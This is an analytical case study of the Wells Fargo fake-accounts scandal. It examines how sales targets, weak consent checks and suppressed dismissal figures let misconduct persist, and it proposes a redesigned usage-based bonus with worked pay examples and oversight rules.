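In late 2012, one of Tolstedt's senior staff suggested that the bank stop paying bonuses for accounts that never received money and debit cards that nobody used. The bank admitted that Tolstedt was unwilling to change the sales model fundamentally. Leaders saw the proposal and did not adopt it, which is strong evidence of lack of care.

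Tolstedt's team tolerated unused accounts because they feared that strict quality rules would make staff too cautious and lose the bank good sales. Witnesses said Raphaelson considered it acceptable to sell ten poor accounts to get one good one. The bank could have tested whether the fear was justified by changing the bonus in a few regions, but Tolstedt didn't agree to a trial that excluded second checking accounts until 2016, and the bank ended sales goals before the trial began.

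The bank did add the funding rate to some pay plans. From 2010, district managers risked losing part of their bonus if the rate fell below 85%, and by the end of 2013 it also affected bankers' pay. But simulated funding made accounts look used when they weren't, so the rate became a less reliable check. The minimum also became a target. The head of the Arizona region told a district manager to aim for the required 87.5% and warned of the "opportunity costs" of funding every account.

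#### Consent

Wells Fargo had rules against opening accounts without customers' consent and dismissed people who broke them, so leaving consent out of the sales count could have been reasonable. But the rules were not enough, and allegations of sales misconduct rose from 288 in the second quarter of 2007 to 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013. Lack of customer consent was the largest category, accounting for 39% of allegations between 2008 and early 2016.

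Senior leaders learned in 2013 that the bank was dismissing about 1% of the division's staff each year for such violations. They were pleased because they thought the other 99% were behaving properly, but the figure included only people the bank had caught. Cost is a poor excuse for not checking consent more widely, because after the scandal the bank began sending customers an automatic email soon after an account was opened.

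#### Need

Customers' need for a product was harder to measure. In August 2012, a member of Raphaelson's team wrote that it would be hard to separate bad sales from the "bread-maker effect", where a customer intends to use a product but never does. The difficulty of measuring need fairly explains the ambiguous cases, but not a second checking account opened on the same day as the first.

#### Pressure on staff

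The division's annual staff turnover was at least 30% from 2011 to 2015 and reached 41% in 2012. Leaders compared the branches with shops, where high turnover is normal, and one witness said Tolstedt believed there were always people willing to work in the branches. The directors concluded that the positive overall results of the bank's staff surveys had helped to hide the problem.

#### Harm to customers

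Until Los Angeles sued in May 2015, people at the bank generally assumed that unauthorised accounts cost customers nothing. The bank later found that about 85,000 of the suspect deposit accounts had incurred roughly $2 million in fees. The directors suggest that staff may have misunderstood how the computer system collected fees, which would make this a case of ignorance. But the bank had been dismissing people over such accounts for more than a decade, and it would have found the fees if it had searched its own records. The documents don't show whether anyone deliberately avoided looking, as people do in experiments on wilful ignorance.

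### Why the targets lasted so long

#### Poor design

The targets required more sales than customers wanted and gave credit for accounts of little value. As the multitask model predicts, staff put their effort into what counted toward the targets. In 2012, the bank's auditors nevertheless judged that service and quality measures balanced the sales incentives, but they relied mainly on the written plans and did not interview bankers.

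However, Tolstedt understood the danger in 2004, when she wrote to John Stumpf, later the chief executive, that rewarding bankers for "sales per day alone" was "asking for trouble". The formula also doesn't explain why misconduct was worse in some places. Los Angeles and Arizona, where managers applied especially strong pressure, had the most suspected simulated funding. Allegations fell after 2013, but by then the bank had both eased its goals and increased monitoring, so the two effects are hard to separate.

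#### Information that did not reach the top

Wells Fargo let each division run its own affairs, including most of its risk management and personnel work. In 2012, Tolstedt told a regional leader who had raised concerns about sales pressure to stop talking to the bank's chief risk officer. In May 2015, a board committee asked how many people Tolstedt's division had dismissed for sales violations. Staff removed the division-wide figure from the presentation, and the directors heard only about 230 dismissals from one investigation. The division had lost 1,229 people over sales violations in 2013 and 1,293 in 2014. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2023), Tolstedt agreed to plead guilty to obstructing a bank examination.

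A lack of information explains why the board was slow to act, but not why the Community Bank division kept its sales targets, since the people who set them had the information. John Stumpf, the chief executive, also knew by late 2013 that the division was dismissing about 1,000 people a year. Since at least 2002, the board's audit committee had received papers that mentioned sales "gaming", though not as a major risk.

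The directors also had an interest in emphasising what others had kept from them. The California State Assembly notes that the four directors who oversaw the investigation included the chair of the board's Risk Committee. *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) calls such reports only nominally independent. *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers* (Bloxham, 2017) argues that the directors failed to identify the root causes. The emails and dismissal figures are therefore better evidence than the directors' judgement of their own conduct.

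#### Indifference

Leaders of the division called accounts that customers didn't want or use "slippage" and accepted them as a normal part of doing business. Some executives also had a reason to keep the number of accounts high, because their pay depended partly on growth in cross-selling. In October 2012, the division's risk officer asked why Tolstedt was making a plan that they knew was unattainable. A colleague answered that the published cross-selling figure had Tolstedt "backed up against the wall".

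In 2015, the division began developing a second figure that counted only products in use. Its leaders recognised that up to 10% of the products in the published figure had gone unused during the past year. With an average of about six products per household, that is up to 0.6 unused products per household. They never published the new figure, partly because they feared that investors would ask about past sales practices.

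The directors' analysts found a much smaller effect. Removing unfunded accounts, suspected simulated funding and possibly unauthorised credit cards lowered the figure by at most 0.04. Fake accounts made little difference to what investors saw, probably because the bank usually closed unfunded accounts within about 90 days. Unused products may have made a substantial difference, since unused debit cards could stay in the figure for up to four years.

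Tolstedt's division tried to reduce misconduct by setting up task forces, training staff, improving its monitoring and slightly lowering its goals for 2013. The directors thought she had probably withheld information to deal with the problem in her own way, rather than to encourage misconduct, but she declined to be interviewed. The documents are much better evidence of indifference to unused accounts than of a wish for fraud. The bank's structure made it easier for the division to resist people who objected.

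### A better target

After ending its product sales goals, Wells Fargo made base pay a larger share of total pay and tied bonuses to customer service. A bank that still wanted to reward sales could use the following rules.

| Criterion | Measure | Effect on pay |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The customer regularly uses the product in the sixth month, not counting transfers between their own accounts | 50 cents per product, up to $250 a quarter |
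| Consent | The customer confirms the sale through contact details that branch staff can't change | No credit and no account without confirmation |
| Need | Reviewers from outside the branches ask a random sample of customers why they took the product | None |
| Pressure on staff | An outside firm runs an anonymous survey, and the bank tracks turnover | None |
| Harm | The bank looks for fees on inactive accounts and refunds them automatically | None |

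Managers would also have to stop using sales figures in rankings, performance ratings and dismissals. Otherwise, the new bonus would leave the main source of pressure in place.

Suppose a branch has three bankers, who all meet the minimum requirements and work 60 days in a quarter. The old rule pays them the 2012 sales bonuses. The new rule adds $240 to each banker's quarterly salary and pays 50 cents for each product in use.

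| Banker | Products sold | In use after six months | Old bonus | New salary increase and bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 780 | 320 | $800 | $400 |
| Ben | 660 | 400 | $500 | $440 |
| Carla | 480 | 440 | $0 | $460 |

Both rules cost the branch $1,300, but the old rule pays the most to Ana, whose customers use the fewest products, and nothing to Carla, whose customers use the most. If Ana had sold only 779 products, opening one more on the last day would have earned her $300 under the old rule. Under the new rule, it would have earned her 50 cents at most, and only if the customer used it.

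The new incentive is deliberately weak. Carla earns only $60 more than Ana, which may not be enough to keep an excellent salesperson. The bank could raise the rate later if the checks on need and pressure showed no decline. It should also pay employees who leave before the six months are up, since a third or more of employees might leave within a year.

#### Checking the new target

The reviewers' calls would be a held-out measure. At Wells Fargo, customer survey scores affected pay, and one branch manager and her staff deleted at least 192 phone numbers so the bank couldn't survey those customers. The reviewers should therefore use contact details the branch can't edit.

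The calls could also check whether customers remember agreeing to the account. Reviewers would need about 1,140 answers in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in consent from 98% to 96%. The branch sold only 1,920 products in the quarter, so comparing regions makes more sense. A single confirmed forgery would still justify an investigation at the branch.

#### Who may change it

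A committee outside the Community Bank should control the formula, with members from risk management, personnel and the branches. The head of the Community Bank could suggest changes but not block them. The committee should send complete dismissal figures straight to the board.

It should also agree in advance on results that would suspend the bonus. One possible trigger is a funding rate below 85%, the minimum that Wells Fargo set for district managers in 2010. If the rate fell evenly between 2005 and 2012, it would have dropped below 85% around 2008 or 2009, several years before allegations peaked. The rate used for the trigger should count only money from outside the bank, because staff could inflate it by moving money between a customer's accounts.

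### Faults the redesign would not have prevented

Even without an official target, a district manager could put pressure on staff by phoning a branch several times a day to ask about sales, which would frighten people who had seen colleagues lose their jobs. The staff survey might reveal this, but only after it had happened, and the finding would help only if the committee could discipline the manager.

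The redesign also does not change the executives' incentives. They would still gain from a rising number of products per household, and the new bonus might slow that rise, so they could bring back informal goals or weaken the committee. To prevent this, the board would have to change the executives' pay and publish the share of products that customers use. New branch targets also would not stop an executive from misleading the board or a regulator.

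Staff might also make unused products look used. Under the old rules, some encouraged customers to make a token payment so that a bill-payment account would count as a sale. Faking regular use six months later would take more work for only 50 cents, but a banker who feared for her job might still try.

Customers can also use a product that is bad for them. Someone who pays overdraft fees every month is using her account, so the formula would reward the banker who opened it, even if a cheaper account would have suited her better. This would be hard to detect except through the reviewers' questions about need.
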